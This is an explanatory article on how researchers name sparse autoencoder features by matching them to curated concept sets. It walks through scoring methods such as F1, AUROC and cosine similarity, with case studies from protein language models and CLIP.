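# Naming sparse autoencoder features with curated concept sets

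## What does it mean to name a feature with a curated concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It splits that activity into thousands of components, called features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic text or apostrophes. After training, the features have numbers instead of names. Naming them with a curated concept set means taking a list of concepts that people wrote beforehand and finding out which features go with which concepts. The practice is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by analysing its internal computation.

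### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic studied a layer of a small language model where this list holds 512 numbers, one for each neuron. A neuron fires when its number rises above zero. The list is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the activation space, with one axis per neuron. Image networks also have activations, which describe a picture or a patch of one.

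Reading such a list neuron by neuron works for some neurons, but neurons with several meanings, called polysemantic neurons, are common. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they can sit in the same layer as neurons with a single meaning. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether cats and cars share some subtle visual property that would explain this, and found that the neuron responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts. A neuron in the language model of Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2020 count in which the neurons of a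 small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

The leading explanation is superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can store more concepts than that if their directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, because a concept that is present also registers faintly along the directions of others. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, point out that this tradeoff is worthwhile only if each concept is absent most of the time. Languages fit this condition well, since a passage is seldom in Korean and Russian at once, and Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

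Superposition is still a hypothesis, and it is probably not the only cause. Bricken and colleagues give a small example that involves no superposition. Suppose text comes in four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in A, the model is always right in A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, so training favours it.

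### How an SAE splits an activation

An SAE replaces the neurons with a much longer list of units. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. In an SAE, the middle layer is usually wider than the input, but only a few of its units may be active at a time. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain the intuition in *Position*: a whole body of text covers many concepts, but any one sentence contains few of them.

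With *x* for the model's activation on one token, the usual form has two equations:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

For each feature, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, adds a constant, and applies a function σ that sets the result to zero unless it is high enough. This gives the sparse code *f(x)*, a long list of feature activations, almost all of them zero. Each feature also has a decoder vector, which is a direction in the activation space and a column of the matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub>. The decoder multiplies each active feature's vector by that feature's activation, then adds the results and a constant to get *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. The set of all features is the SAE's dictionary.

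Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared distance between *x* and *x̂* plus a penalty for activity in the code. A coefficient on the penalty sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues penalised the sum of the feature activations. An SAE could lower this penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate, so Cunningham and colleagues held the vectors at a fixed length. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) penalise the number of active features directly. Their SAEs cover every layer of Google's Gemma 3 language models. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 to about a million features, with training targets of between 10 and 150 active features per token.

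The features are easier to interpret than the neurons, at least in the case that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely. One author, working blind, rated a sample of features and neurons on how well a single explanation fitted each one at every level of activity. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. This is one rater's judgment on a small sample. The team also had a language model explain features and neurons and predict their activity from the explanations, and its predictions were better for the features.

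### Why the features have no names

The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparse codes but has no term for concepts, so training produces whatever features serve those two goals. Each feature has an encoder vector, a decoder vector and a position in the list, but no name. For example, the Arabic script feature in the work of Bricken and colleagues is A/1/3450, and someone had to look at the text on which it fires to learn that it relates to Arabic.

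A person can name a few features by hand. Bricken and colleagues called their rating procedure "labor intensive", though it covered only 412 ranges of activity from 162 features and neurons, and their dictionary had 4,096 features. Larger dictionaries would take far too long. At one minute per feature, one reader would need more than eight working years for a dictionary of a million features, which is only one SAE at one place in the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page reports millions of features for its models. Most researchers therefore use a language model, which reads examples on which a feature fires and writes a free-text description, or machine-written label. The alternative is to start from a curated set of concepts.

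### Concept sets

Peng and colleagues define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have. A concept set is a list of concepts that someone fixes before examining any feature. There are two kinds of concept set, and they call for quite different methods.

An annotated concept set includes data that marks each concept as present or absent in each example. For instance, someone could go through a family photo archive and mark whether each picture shows a dog, a beach or snow. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) represents such a set as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each concept and a column for each image. Running the same images through the model and its SAE gives each feature a row of the same length, with a one for every image on which the feature fires. To name a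 feature, one compares its row with the concept rows.

A word-list concept set contains words but no annotated examples to compare a feature with, so something else has to connect the words to the feature. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of work on image models that uses CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in a common space, to pair the images that activate a unit most strongly with phrases from a prepared list. Word lists are easier to extend than annotated sets, where each new concept requires marking more examples. However, a match made this way depends on the connecting model as well as on the feature.

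With either kind, a feature and a concept match when their score passes a stated threshold, and the concept becomes the feature's curated label.

### What a label claims

Someone who labels a feature "Arabic script" claims that it fires on Arabic script and not on other text. Bricken and colleagues tested both parts of this claim. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, so the feature is highly selective. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is highly active. The feature is less reliable at catching all Arabic script. In their examples, it misses the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fires there instead. They could run the test because a rule based on character codes can identify Arabic tokens. They acknowledge that they picked this feature partly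 for that reason, and that no such simple rule exists for, say, text about fantasy games. For concepts like these, an annotated concept set provides labels made by people.

A feature could score perfectly on both halves without encoding the concept. Klotz and colleagues warn that a feature may track something that merely accompanies the concept, such as a typical background. In a collection of bird photographs, for example, a feature for open water could score well on "duck". They suggest comparing two images that differ in exactly one attribute and checking whether the feature changes with it.

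A feature may match a concept that the model doesn't use. An SAE trains only on activations, without information about what later layers do with them, so, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge, its features could in principle reflect patterns in the data that play no part in the model's function. Showing that the model uses a feature requires an intervention. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic feature from the activations and ran the rest of the model, its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. Cunningham and colleagues did the same with a feature that fires on apostrophes, and the main effect was to lower the model's score for a following "s", as in "let's". Both results supported the features' labels. Matching a feature to a concept set includes no such test, so the resulting label describes only when the feature fires.

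### Network Dissection

The procedure predates SAEs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied it to the neurons of image-recognition networks (strictly, channels, each of which responds to one pattern at every position in the image). Its concept set, Broden, merged five existing image collections, most of them labelled down to the pixel, and covered 1,197 visual concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Every concept was an English word with at least ten sample images, and a pixel could have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counted as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each neuron, the team found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of image positions and marked the regions above that level. They scored the neuron against each concept by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the neuron's regions and the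 concept's regions divided by the area they cover together, with both totals taken over the whole dataset. A neuron with a score above 0.04 counted as a detector for the concept. This is a low threshold, since two areas of equal size exceed it if they share 8% of each. Bau and colleagues reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of the networks stable.

A neuron that passed the threshold for several concepts was labelled with only the top-scoring one, so the cat-and-car neuron's label would have omitted most of its meanings. Among neurons for which people had already agreed on a description, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the deepest layer tested, against 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, and the team attributed the shortfall there to a lack of suitable colour and texture concepts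 in Broden. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts matched any neuron at all, and that a match does not show whether the network would behave differently without the neuron. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of a layer's activation space, which preserves all the information in it, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. How much one can name therefore depends on the directions one uses, and an SAE provides a new set of directions, learned to separate what the neurons mix.

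Curated labels for SAE features can go wrong in three ways. The feature may respond to something other than the concept it matched. The match may be a coincidence, since a large dictionary and a large concept set allow very many pairings. Or the set may not include the concept that fits the feature.

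## How is a feature matched to a concept by where it fires?

With an annotated concept set, naming a feature means finding the concept whose marked examples coincide best with the examples on which the feature fires. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the activation of every feature on every annotated example.
2. Choose a threshold and turn each activation into "on" or "off".
3. Score each feature against each concept by how well the "on" examples agree with the marked ones.
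4. Give the feature the name of its best-scoring concept, provided that the score passes a minimum.
5. Score the chosen pair again on examples that played no part in the choice, and drop the name if the pair fails there.

An example can be a whole image, as in the work of Klotz and colleagues, or as small as one token. Language models produce activations for each token, so if the annotations describe passages, the researcher needs a rule for combining the activations of a passage's tokens. One simple rule counts a feature as on if it fires anywhere in the passage.

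### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose an annotated set has 1,000 passages, and 100 of them are about dogs. A feature fires on 80 passages, and 60 of those are about dogs.

| | About dogs | Not about dogs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Feature off | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the feature's firings where the concept is present, here 60/80 = 0.75. Firing elsewhere lowers precision, but the measure doesn't count the examples of the concept that the feature misses, so a feature that fired on a single dog passage and nowhere else would have a precision of 1.

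Recall is the share of the concept's cases on which the feature fires, here 60/100 = 0.60. A feature can raise its recall by firing more widely, and one that fired on all 1,000 passages would have a recall of 1.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

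F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a feature scores well only if both are high. The feature that fires on everything has a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of its precision and recall is 0.55. The feature that fires once has an F1 of 0.02.

F1 also leaves out the 880 passages where the feature is off and there is no dog. Accuracy includes them, which makes it nearly useless for rare concepts. The dog feature classifies 94% of the passages correctly, but a feature that never fired would still classify 90% correctly.

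Intersection over union, which Bau and colleagues used for Network Dissection, is closely related to F1. The dog feature fires on 60 passages about dogs, and 120 passages are about dogs, set off the feature, or both, so its intersection over union is 60/120, or 0.5. If *I* is the intersection over union, F1 equals 2*I*/(1 + *I*), so the two measures always rank pairs in the same order. Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08. A common threshold for SAE features is an F1 of 0.5, which is much stricter. But a feature with perfect recall can pass it with a precision just above one third, so nearly two thirds of its firings can lie outside the concept it is named after.

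### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a feature is more active on a random example of the concept than on a random example without it, with ties counting half. If the concept is dogs, an unrelated feature would score about 0.5, and a feature that was more active on every passage about dogs than on any passage not about dogs would score 1.

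The on/off table is enough to compute the dog feature's AUROC. A random dog passage ranks above a random other passage if the feature is on for the first and off for the second, which has a probability of 0.60 × 880/900, or 0.587. The two tie with a probability of 0.404, and ties count half, which adds 0.202 for a total of 0.79. Using the actual activations could only move this to between 0.78 and 0.80, because nearly all the ties are between passages where the feature is off.

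AUROC measures how well a feature ranks passages about the concept above other passages, regardless of how rare the concept is. Suppose the annotated set had 99,900 passages on other subjects instead of 900, and the feature still fired on one in 45 of them. Its AUROC would still be 0.79, but it would now fire on 2,220 passages that aren't about dogs, so its precision would fall to 0.03 and its F1 to 0.05. So a feature can have a good AUROC even if almost all the passages it fires on are outside the concept. F1 does depend on how common the concept is in the annotated set, so a set in which people have collected many dog passages will make a dog feature look more precise than it is on ordinary text.

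### Thresholds and the choice of a name

A higher activation threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic script feature, for instance, is most selective when it fires strongly. Suppose a higher threshold leaves the dog feature on for 50 passages, 48 of them about dogs. Precision rises to 0.96, recall falls to 0.48, and F1 drops from 0.67 to 0.64. The lower threshold has the better F1, but someone who wanted a reliable sign that a passage is about dogs would prefer the higher one.

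A weighted version of F1 can express that preference. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall, it is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

and values of β below 1 give precision more weight. With β = 0.5, the dog feature scores 0.71 at the lower threshold and 0.80 at the higher one, so the order reverses. Klotz and colleagues recommend this setting when they match a concept to a group of features, because the other members of the group can catch what one feature misses.

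The researchers count a feature as on whenever its activation is above zero. This ignores how strongly it fires, so a feature that fired weakly on wolves and strongly on dogs would look the same as one that fired equally on both. They chose this deliberately because they think a feature that uses different strengths for different concepts has not separated those concepts properly and deserves a low score.

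The search can start from concepts or from features. Klotz and colleagues evaluate an SAE by finding the best feature for each concept, but to name features, one finds the best concept for each feature. If two features have F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.60 for "dog", a search by concept keeps only the better one, while a search by feature can give both the name. Either search returns a best match even when every candidate is poor, so the procedure needs a minimum score.

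The highest score in a large search is usually due partly to luck. Scoring the best match again on held-out examples removes that luck, but it doesn't correct for a misleading pattern present in both sets of examples. For instance, a feature for open water that is mistaken for a duck feature in one half of a photograph collection will probably be mistaken for one in the other half too.

### InterPLM

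In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied the procedure to ESM-2-8M, the smallest of Meta's ESM-2 protein language models, which has six layers with 320 neurons each. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token and is trained to predict hidden ones. Proteins suit the method because biologists have spent decades labeling what individual stretches of them do.

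For each layer, Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs with different settings on activations from five million proteins. Each SAE had 10,240 features, 32 times the number of neurons. They paired each concept with its best feature in each SAE, then kept the SAE in each layer with the highest average score across concepts. The concept set was used both to select the SAEs and to name their features, so the results come from the SAEs that matched it best.

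The concepts came from Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt protein database that experts curate by hand. They include binding sites, chemical modifications, short motifs, and domains (parts of a protein with their own structure or function). Simon and Zou drew 50,000 proteins of fewer than 1,024 amino acids and split them into a validation half and a test half. They kept a concept if the validation half had more than 10 separate instances of it or more than 1,500 amino acids marked with it, which left 433 concepts.

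Because features differ in how strongly they fire, Simon and Zou divided each feature's activations by its maximum over 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins. They then tried five thresholds (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 of that maximum) and kept the one with the best F1 for each feature-concept pair. With 10,240 features and 433 concepts, there were about 4.4 million pairs and 22 million scores per layer. A pair counted as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 on both halves.

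The test half may not be fully independent of the other half. Proteins come in families of similar sequences, and Simon and Zou do not mention keeping each family within one half, so close relatives could appear in both. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, describes a stricter split that groups proteins by similarity and puts each group entirely on one side, so that a method is tested on new families. Overlap matters less here than it would for a model trained on the annotations, because the SAEs were not trained on them and only the choice of SAEs, pairs and thresholds could overfit. But a match confirmed on relatives of the same proteins is weaker evidence that the feature would also fire on the concept in a new family.

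### Recall per domain

A domain can be hundreds of amino acids long, and a feature often fires on only a few of them. Feature f/7653, from the fourth layer, fires on two positions in the domain of tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes. The test half contains 45 of these proteins. The feature fires on both positions in every one of them and never outside the domain, so its precision is 1. But it covers only 90 of the roughly 8,000 amino acids in the 45 domains, so its recall is 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02.

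Simon and Zou considered this penalty unfair and changed how they counted recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{amino acids with the concept on which the feature fires}}{\text{all amino acids on which the feature fires}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains in which the feature correctly fires at least once}}{\text{all domains with the concept}}$$

Under this rule, f/7653 finds 45 domains out of 45. Its recall becomes 1.0, and so does its F1.

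There is a good case for the change. Under ordinary recall, a feature that covered all of one tyrosine recombinase domain and missed the other 44 would score about 0.02, twice as much as f/7653, even though f/7653 is a better indicator of whether a protein has the domain.

The name "tyrosine recombinase domain" correctly describes which proteins activate the feature but greatly overstates how much of the protein it fires on. Simon and Zou linked another group of features to protein kinases, a different family of enzymes. One of these features fires on a helix and strand just before the catalytic loop, and others fire at different spots near the loop. Labeling them all "protein kinase domain" would hide these differences.

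The scoring also favours broad names over narrow ones. If a domain always contains one binding site and both are in the concept set, a feature that fires exactly on the site has perfect precision and recall for both, so they tie. If the feature occasionally fires one position to the side, its precision drops for the site but not for the domain, because the neighbouring position is still inside the domain. The domain then scores higher, although the site describes the feature better.

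Features that detect a protein family or domain but fire on only a few amino acids in each member seem to be common. *RumiFold* (2026), which presents a language model trained to predict protein structures, compares SAE features with 562 concepts that apply to single amino acids and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins. Most of the features that received a label in that comparison are of this kind.

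The same effect may partly explain the results in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025). The paper applies Simon and Zou's scoring to ESM2-3B, a much larger model of the same family, with 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. About 76% of the domain concepts had at least one feature with an F1 above 0.5, but only about 15% of the motif concepts did. Domains are larger than motifs, and this scoring gives a feature credit for firing anywhere in a domain. But the model may also represent domains more distinctly, and these figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

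A broad name is adequate for sorting proteins into families, but studying mutations requires the exact positions where a feature fires. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports that a mutation tends to damage a protein more when it silences a labelled feature at more positions. A domain-level name leaves out the positions this analysis relies on. Reporting recall both per domain and per amino acid would show readers how much of the domain a feature covers. For f/7653, the values are 1.0 and 0.011, which means the feature fires somewhere in every instance of the domain but on only about 1% of the domain's amino acids.

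The modified F1 is also harder to interpret than the ordinary one. Its precision counts amino acids and its recall counts domains, so the two no longer come from a single table like the one for the dog feature. The relation to intersection over union therefore no longer holds. Since one hit per domain is enough, many features will have a recall near 1, and for them the threshold of 0.5 requires only that a little over a third of their firings fall inside the concept. Some of the remaining firings may not be errors, because Simon and Zou found several cases where the database lacked an annotation.

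### How many matches InterPLM found

The preprint reports up to 2,548 matched features in a layer, covering up to 143 of the 433 concepts. ESM-2-8M's neurons had at most 46 matches in a layer, covering 15 concepts. Bulloni and colleagues, citing the version published in *Nature Methods* in 2025, give 2,309 matched features, which is the better figure to use because it is later. Their counts of 46 neuron matches and 143 concepts are the same as the preprint's.

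Both figures probably count feature-concept pairs, although the preprint's abstract and one of its captions refer to features. Its methods section describes finding all pairs with an F1 above 0.5 on the validation half and reporting how many also pass on the test half. The preprint also states that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of the features across layers. If that holds for every layer, fewer than 2,048 of a layer's 10,240 features are labelled, so neither 2,548 nor 2,309 can be the number of different labelled features in one layer.

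One feature can easily form pairs with two concepts. The concept set contains both "transit peptide" of any kind and "transit peptide" for mitochondria, so a feature that fires only on the mitochondrial kind has perfect precision for both. Parsan and colleagues, who followed the same method, explicitly count pairs. One of their SAEs for the larger model produced 2,677 pairs over 233 concepts, more than 11 per concept.

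| InterPLM | Units per layer | Most matches in a layer | Most concepts in a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 10,240 | 2,309 (preprint: 2,548) | 143 |
| Neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| SAE features, shuffled model | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

The fifty-fold difference in matches between features and neurons partly reflects the SAE having 32 times as many units. Per unit, there are about 0.23 matches for features and 0.14 for neurons. The number of concepts matched is more informative, since repeated matches to one concept don't raise it. Features matched 143 concepts and neurons matched 15, though there were 32 times as many features that could match each concept. The comparison may also understate how well neurons match concepts. Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1 and counted it as on when its value was high, so a neuron that marked a concept with an unusually low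 value would not have matched.

The counts vary considerably with the choice of SAE. Parsan and colleagues also trained two SAEs on ESM-2-8M, the model that Simon and Zou used, with 20,480 features each. They found 287 pairs over 72 concepts with one and 844 pairs over 95 concepts with the other. These figures are well below Simon and Zou's, even though the dictionaries were twice the size. The two teams used different SAE designs and somewhat different concept sets, and Simon and Zou had selected their SAEs for good concept scores. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap. The layer also matters. According to a review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of scientific work, more features seem to pass the threshold in layer 5 than in layer 4, where Simon and Zou focused.

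### The shuffled-weight control

A dictionary of 10,240 features might match many concepts because it is large, or because protein sequences contain obvious patterns that would appear in any model's activations. To test this, Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix and bias of ESM-2-8M, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps its architecture and the distribution of its weights. They ran the same proteins through the shuffled model, trained new SAEs on its activations and repeated the matching. They tried six settings per layer for these SAEs and 20 for those trained on the original model.

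No feature from the shuffled model matched any Swiss-Prot concept. Since the control SAEs were as large as the real ones, size alone can't explain the matches in the trained model. The control was at a slight disadvantage because it was tried with fewer settings, but 14 more attempts seem unlikely to have closed a gap between zero and more than two thousand.

However, hundreds of features from the shuffled model matched a type of amino acid, such as glycine. The shuffled model still receives a different input for each type, and its activations preserve enough of that difference for an SAE to find it. If the concept set had consisted of the 20 amino acids, the shuffled model would have produced many matches without learning anything about proteins. The control is therefore informative for concepts that depend on context, such as domains, but much less so for those that can be read directly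 from the input.

A match also doesn't show what the feature has learned to recognise. Members of a protein family usually share both a function and a similar sequence, so a feature labelled "binding site" may respond to the family's typical sequence whether or not the site works. The reviewers on PREreview asked whether such features change in related proteins that have lost the function. Comparing those proteins with working ones would help show whether a feature responds to the function or the sequence, much as paired images help separate possible explanations in vision models.

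## How is a feature matched to a concept when there are only words?

A word-list concept set has no labeled examples, so researchers can't compute precision, recall or F1. Instead, they represent a concept word and a feature as vectors in the same space and measure how close the two vectors are.

The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two vectors *a* and *b*, it is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

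which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A word becomes a vector by passing through an embedding model, a network that maps texts with similar meanings to nearby points. The feature can enter the comparison through a written description of it or through its decoder vector.

### Comparing words with machine-written labels

In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used written descriptions of features to match them to concepts. Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, lets a user load a concept set and browse the matching features. They tried it on about 65,000 Gemma Scope features in each of the 26 layers of Google's gemma-2-2b, or about 1.7 million in all. Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring SAE features, supplies a machine-written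 label for each feature and computes the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of the label and the concept word. By default, the tool shows features with a similarity above 0.5, and users can change this threshold.

The team used two concept sets. THINGSplus, which people compiled, has 1,448 concepts in 53 categories, such as "panda" under mammals and "breadsticks" under food. The team compiled the other with a language model, and it has 1,683 academic subjects in eight disciplines.

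The tool plots the retrieved features on a map. In the first layer, features for food and electronic devices are mixed together, while in the last layer they form clearer groups. The comparison of words and labels only decides which features appear, and their positions depend on the features' own vectors, so the comparison doesn't produce this pattern by itself. Some borders between categories also make sense. For example, one small cluster between food and animals contains sugar, honey and bee.

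More broadly, Yan and colleagues report that the THINGSplus features form a dense cluster in the early layers, split into two large clusters in the middle layers and come together again in the deeper ones. They interpret this as the model moving from general representations to specialised ones and then integrating them. The features for academic subjects changed much less, which they attribute to the subjects being more abstract.

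There is little evidence for this interpretation. The map reduces thousands of dimensions to two, and the team built the tool because such maps distort distances. Their alternative view, a graph that links overlapping neighbourhoods of features, shows many small clusters in the middle layers instead of two large ones. The retrieved features also differ from layer to layer, so a change in the picture could come from the labels as well as the model. The findings are exploratory and rest on selected examples. The paper reports no numerical test of how well the categories separate, and no check that the retrieved features fire on the concepts.

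A word match can miss the intended sense. When Yan and colleagues searched for "fox", the tool consistently returned features related to Fox News, across layers. A bare word carries no context, and a label that mentions Fox News contains the word, so it can score well even if the user meant the animal. Yan and colleagues cite this search as an example of relationships that persist across layers, since "wolf" is the nearest neighbour each time. That neighbour suggests the features may have something to do with animals too. Perhaps they respond to the word "fox" in any sense, and the labels record only the most common one. The labels can't settle this, but testing the features on a few dozen passages about foxes and about the television channel could.

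Matching can also miss a correct concept. A feature that fires on foxes might have the label "nocturnal predators", which could score below 0.5 for "fox", so the match would never appear. And if the label is wrong, the concept word will be wrong too. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the quality of the machine-written labels. The comparison uses no other information about the feature, so a match adds no new evidence about what the feature does. The method is still useful for finding candidates in a huge collection of features.

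Putting the word in a sentence helps to fix its sense. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, describes searching for features by giving the model a short text and looking at which features fire most strongly on a chosen word. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were:

- a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- one for the word "bridge" in several languages
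- one for words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
- one for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- one for the names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

This search uses the features' actual activity, but a single sentence can't show which of the five features should be named "bridge", because it is like an annotated set with one positive example and no negative ones. The researchers relied on machine-written labels to tell the candidates apart.

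### Comparing words with decoder vectors

Image-text models such as CLIP allow a more direct comparison. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give each picture and its caption embeddings with high cosine similarity. If an SAE learns to reconstruct the image embeddings, its decoder vectors lie in the space that CLIP also uses for text, so one can compare a decoder vector with the embedding of any word without a written description of the feature.

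Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, introduced this method. With *p*<sub>c</sub> for the decoder vector of feature *c*, *T*(*v*) for the text embedding of a word *v* and *V* for the vocabulary, the name is

$$s_c = \arg\max_{v \in V}\, \cos\big(p_c,\, T(v)\big)$$

The feature takes the name of the word with the highest cosine similarity. The paper's formula has arg min, which would choose the least similar word, but the surrounding text describes choosing the closest one. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) gives the same rule with arg max.

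When only one feature is active, the SAE's reconstruction points in the direction of that feature's decoder vector. The vector therefore approximates the embedding of an imaginary picture that shows only that feature's concept. The rule picks the word nearest to the vector because CLIP would score that word highest as a caption for the picture.

Rao and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 features on image embeddings from a version of CLIP and used the 20,000 most frequent English words as the vocabulary. Many of the names fit well. For example, the images that most strongly activated the feature named "asleep" showed sleeping animals of different species. The team chose these examples from features whose decoder vectors were especially close to their names, so the examples show the method at its best.

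The features then served as inputs to image classifiers whose decisions can be explained in terms of named concepts. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, such a classifier was 72.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for one that used the CLIP embeddings directly. This shows that the features preserve useful information, but it is not evidence that the names are correct, since shuffling the names would not change the classifier's predictions.

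The method can extend to other models if a separate CLIP model compares their components with the words. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a search tool that represents each component of a model as a point in a CLIP embedding space and finds the components closest to a word. *From What to How* (2025) also uses a separate CLIP model to score the components of a CLIP SAE against the class names in ImageNet-21k.

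In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP itself to produce sparse embeddings, without using an SAE. The embeddings have 55,296 dimensions, most of which respond to both images and text. These dimensions have no decoder vectors, so the team passed each word in a vocabulary through the text encoder and named each dimension after the words that activated it most. The 98,619-word vocabulary combined the first word of every synonym set in WordNet, a large lexical database, with the 20,000 most common English words.

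Qin and colleagues report that the top words and top images correspond closely for most units. However, even with a large vocabulary, the top word can have the wrong scope. One unit responds to images of British currency, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly city names. The team named it the "British" feature after looking at the words and images together. An automatic rule that used only the top word would probably have named it after a city.

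### Why every feature gets a name

The rule in *Discover-then-Name*, like a search by F1 without a minimum score, always returns a best match, even if the closest word is far away. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from their vocabulary, the rule named two features for different kinds of bridge "prague" and "lisbon". When they added more specific terms, it named the same features "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". A reader couldn't tell from the name alone that "prague" was a poor substitute.

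In a large vocabulary, some words will also be fairly close to a feature's direction by chance. In 768 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. But if a direction is compared with 50,257 random ones, the closest will have a similarity of about 0.15.

These numbers correspond to GPT-2 small, a language model with 768-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In *VASAE*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the features of ordinary SAEs for this model with its token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The nearest token typically had a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2, about what chance would give. The comparison with chance is rough because real token embeddings aren't scattered evenly, but it suggests that the nearest token is a poor source of names for these features, and helps explain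 why researchers use this method mainly with image-text models.

Closeness can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues trained another SAE with an extra term in the loss that pulls each decoder vector towards the nearest token. In the first eleven layers of GPT-2 small, between 89% and 94% of its features had a similarity of at least 0.8 to a token, and the reconstructions were as accurate as before. But the term rewards closeness to any token, whether or not that token describes when the feature fires. Zhang and colleagues caution that the token is a starting point for investigation, and that the feature's meaning still has to be established from its activity or its effects.

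### Setting a threshold

Zaigrajew and colleagues introduced a minimum similarity, below which the rule leaves a feature unnamed. They used several kinds of SAE trained on CLIP embeddings, including the Matryoshka SAE, a hierarchical design that learns to reconstruct each embedding at several levels of sparsity at once. Their vocabulary was the most frequent single words in a large collection of image captions.

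They counted a name as valid only if its similarity was above 0.42 and at least twice that of the second-best word. They also allowed only one concept per feature, because the vocabulary contains variants such as "bird" and "birdie". The table gives results for dictionaries of 6,144 features. The TopK SAE keeps the 32 most active features for each image. The ReLU SAE penalises the sum of the activations, here with the weakest penalty they tested.

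| SAE | Similarity above 0.42 | Top word at least twice as close as the next | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4,081 | 999 | 216 |
| Matryoshka | 1,136 | 1,429 | 140 |
| ReLU | 351 | 169 | 8 |

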